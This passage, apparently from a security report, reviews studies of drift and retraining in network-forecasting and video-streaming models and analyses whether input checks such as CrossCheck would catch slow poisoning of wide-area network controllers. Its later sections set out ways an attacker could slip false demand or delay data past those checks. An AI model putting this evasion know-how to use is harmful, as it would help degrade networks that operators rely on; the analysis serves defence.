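The best long-run data come from a US mobile network. In *LEAF*, Liu, Bronzino and colleagues (2021) used daily records from up to 898 base stations, covering January 2018 to March 2022 in the paper's 2023 revision. They trained supervised models to forecast six measures of demand and service 180 days ahead, then tracked the forecasting error.

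The error in forecasts of data volume jumped in April 2020, during the COVID-19 lockdown, and returned to normal later that year. From March 2021 it rose gradually for about ten months, peaking around January 2022. Four types of model showed the same pattern. An operator looking for gradual poisoning would therefore have seen a slow, lasting change that no attacker had caused. The errors of a controller that reacts within seconds might grow less, because it doesn't have to predict demand six months ahead.

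Regular retraining did not always help. Liu and colleagues retrained a model at fixed intervals on the latest 14 days of data and compared its average error with that of a model they never retrained.

| Forecast | Retrained every 7 days | Every 90 days | Every 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data volume | −40% | −17% | −12% |
| Peak number of active users | −55% | −16% | −0.3% |
| Download speed | −27% | −19% | −15% |
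| Successful connections | −48% | −27% | −19% |
| Dropped calls | +48% | +8% | −4% |
| Gaps in voice data | −0.4% | +42% | +76% |

The last two measures come in bursts, so two weeks of recent data can be a poor guide to the following weeks. Here, weekly retraining on ordinary data increased the error for dropped calls by almost half. This makes poisoning harder to diagnose, because a model that gets worse after retraining may not have been trained on false data.

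Investigating an alarm also takes local knowledge. Liu and colleagues traced much of the worst error in early 2022 to suburban base stations, where people's movements had changed after the winter break. In 2019, the number of active users was harder to predict for several months because records had been lost, which was a problem with the data rather than the network.

Video streaming drifted much less. *Learning in situ* (2019) reports on Puffer, a research service that streams live television and assigns viewers to different control algorithms at random. One algorithm, Fugu, uses a supervised model to predict how long each chunk of video will take to arrive, and a fixed planning rule to choose the picture quality. The researchers retrained the model every day on the previous two weeks of data. In August 2019 they compared it with versions from February, March, April and May, and found no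 significant difference in performance.

That trial could have missed a moderate difference. Only 3% of streams stalled, and even with 1.75 years of video per algorithm, the margin of error on stalling was 10% to 17%. Each version in the August trial had only 106 to 131 days of video. If the margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, the August trial's margin was roughly 20% to 40%.

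Later data support the result. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever, 2024) compared the daily-retrained model with the February 2019 version over almost 900 days. Daily retraining improved picture quality by 0.17% and cut stalling time by 4.17% on average. In some months the retrained model stalled half as much as the old one, and in others twice as much. An operator could freeze the model with little average loss in performance and remove most of an attacker's opportunity to poison it.

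With daily retraining, false data would soon make up most of the training set. About 13% of Fugu's training samples came from the latest day, and each earlier day contributed roughly 10% fewer than the day after it. After one week of poisoning, about 68% of the samples would date from the attack, and after two weeks all of them would.

Dietmüller and colleagues then tested Memento, which retrains only when the stored samples cover enough new conditions. It retrained seven times in about nine months, four of them in the first eight days, and spent 14% less time stalled than the February 2019 model. Fewer updates leave an operator more time to inspect each one. However, Memento keeps rare samples and discards common ones, so unusual false samples could stay in its memory longer than they would under random selection, although it discards some rare samples at random to remove noise. A slow attack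 could also trigger retraining, because Memento compares its current samples with those from the last training, so small changes add up.

Input monitoring can also miss ordinary drift. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) tested a model that predicts which customers will leave a mobile operator. The tests covered three overlapping six-month periods, each starting a month after the one before. Precision fell sharply in the second period, but neither of the study's indicators, which tracked changes in the inputs and missing values, explained the drop. The researchers could measure it only because they later learned which customers had left. A router that relies on client reports may never receive data on true outcomes to check them against.

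There is little other field evidence on how often monitors would raise false alarms. The survey *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026) found that most studies of network performance prediction train a model once and test it once. The few that examine drift or retraining usually use a single testbed or a narrow range of devices.

### What wrong inputs do to wide-area networks

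Large cloud companies connect their data centres with wide-area networks, in which a central program, the controller, assigns traffic to paths. It uses a map of the available links and a demand matrix, which lists how much traffic needs to go from each router to every other router. The controllers in the next two studies calculate paths with a fixed algorithm and do not learn, so the studies show the damage that false inputs cause when there is no learning to make it last.

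*The Case for Validating Inputs in Software-Defined WANs* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) examined every major outage in one large cloud network over five years. Wrong inputs were the most common root cause, responsible for more than a third of the outages, and in each of these cases the controller worked correctly on false information.

In one outage, a new version of the software that measures demand added up the figures incorrectly, and the controller left too little capacity for the missing traffic. In another, a fault made routers send some telemetry messages twice, with one copy randomly showing that no packets had arrived. The control software then treated working connections as failed and stopped using them.

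The follow-up paper, *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), describes an outage in which regional programs drew the map before all their routers had responded. The map was missing about a third of the real capacity. It still passed the controller's checks that the map was not empty and that every region had some capacity. Operators could tighten these checks, but they would then risk rejecting accurate data during a real disaster.

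### Why a lack of incident reports is weak evidence

Krentsel and colleagues describe major outages caused by software and hardware faults, with no attacker involved. Their record can't show whether anyone has gradually poisoned a learning controller, because it covers major outages in a network whose controller doesn't learn. Gradual poisoning might never cause an outage. In the two-path example, switching to path B adds 5 ms to each packet's delay, which users may not notice.

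Finding no public incident reports, even after a thorough search, would prove little. An operator who sees performance decline slowly may attribute it to ordinary drift and retrain the controller, as is usual. If the system keeps only two weeks of data, as Fugu did, the records from before the attack may be gone by the time anyone investigates. Operators may also not disclose the attacks they do find. If attackers had poisoned 20 controllers and each case had a 5% chance of being recognised and published, there would still be a 36% chance of no public report. A lack of reports could equally mean that few networks run controllers of this kind.

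The *CrossCheck* study reports an error much cruder than gradual poisoning that still went unnoticed for most of three days. A software update doubled every demand figure in a copy of the database. People looked at this copy less often because it served long-term capacity planning rather than the live controller.

### Whether input checks would catch a slow lie

CrossCheck, the system in the 2026 paper, compares the controller's inputs with other measurements from the same moment. Most traffic that leaves one end of a link should arrive at the other, and most traffic that enters a router should leave it. If 200 units enter a router and 120 leave over its other links, the remaining link should carry 80. CrossCheck corrects faulty counters by a weighted vote among several such estimates. It then uses the demand matrix to calculate the load on every link. It accepts the matrix if the calculated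 and corrected loads differ by no more than about 5.6% on more than 71.4% of the links.

Krentsel and colleagues ran CrossCheck alongside a production network for four weeks, without letting it affect the controller. It detected the doubled demand and raised no false alarms. This is a good result, but the trial was short. A system that averaged one false alarm every nine days would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in four weeks. In simulations that removed some of the demand, CrossCheck detected 74% of errors that amounted to 2% to 3% of total demand and every error of 5% or more.

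Falsifying the demand matrix gradually would not help an attacker much against CrossCheck. If the false matrix omits another 0.1% of total traffic each day, the error reaches 5% after 50 days, and CrossCheck tests the full 5% rather than the latest 0.1%. Its reference is the traffic counters, which change with real traffic but not with a false demand report, so the operator largely avoids the usual choice between a fixed reference and a moving one.

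False data about a small part of the network could still pass. CrossCheck rejects a matrix only when many links disagree with it, because a few mismatches usually mean a faulty counter. In a network of 1,000 links, about 250 would normally fall outside the 5.6% limit, and CrossCheck would reject the matrix at 286. A false figure for traffic between two routers affects only the links that carry that traffic. If the traffic uses four separate paths of four links each, at most 16 more links fall outside the limit. The false figure would usually go undetected, though it might cause an alarm if unusually many other links disagreed at the time.

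The errors in the simulations were also random, whereas an attacker could choose them. Hodor, the 2024 proposal, checks only the total traffic that enters and leaves the network at each router. An attacker could add 10 units to the demand from A to C and from B to D, and subtract 10 from A to D and from B to C, without changing any of those totals. CrossCheck makes this harder by checking every link along the way. When Krentsel and colleagues simulated errors that both added and removed demand, detection was only slightly worse on the production network. On Abilene, which has just 12 routers, detection approached 90% only when the errors reached 10% of total demand.

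An attacker who falsifies enough of the counters can make them agree with the false demand. Krentsel and colleagues proved that CrossCheck can repair any corruption confined to a single link, and in simulations it tolerated errors in up to 25% of the telemetry without false alarms. But those errors were not coordinated to support a false demand matrix. The earlier 2024 paper left open how well such checks work when several routers report the same wrong value.

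CrossCheck would also miss the ramp on the two-path router, because it collects traffic counts and link status but no delay measurements or client reports. While the reported delay on path A rises from 20 to 25 ms, the traffic entering each link still equals the traffic leaving it. When the router moves its packets to path B, its forwarding table and the traffic counters change together, so the calculated load still matches the measured load, and every check passes before, during and after the switch.

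An operator could apply the same idea to delay. The link delays along a path should add up to roughly the delay that clients report for the whole path. If the links on path A add up to 20 ms and clients report 24 ms, either the reports are false or the extra delay arises outside those links. This comparison would expose clients that gradually falsify their reports, provided the attacker did not also control the link measurements. Like a comparison with trusted probes, it may not expose an attacker on the path who actually delays every packet.
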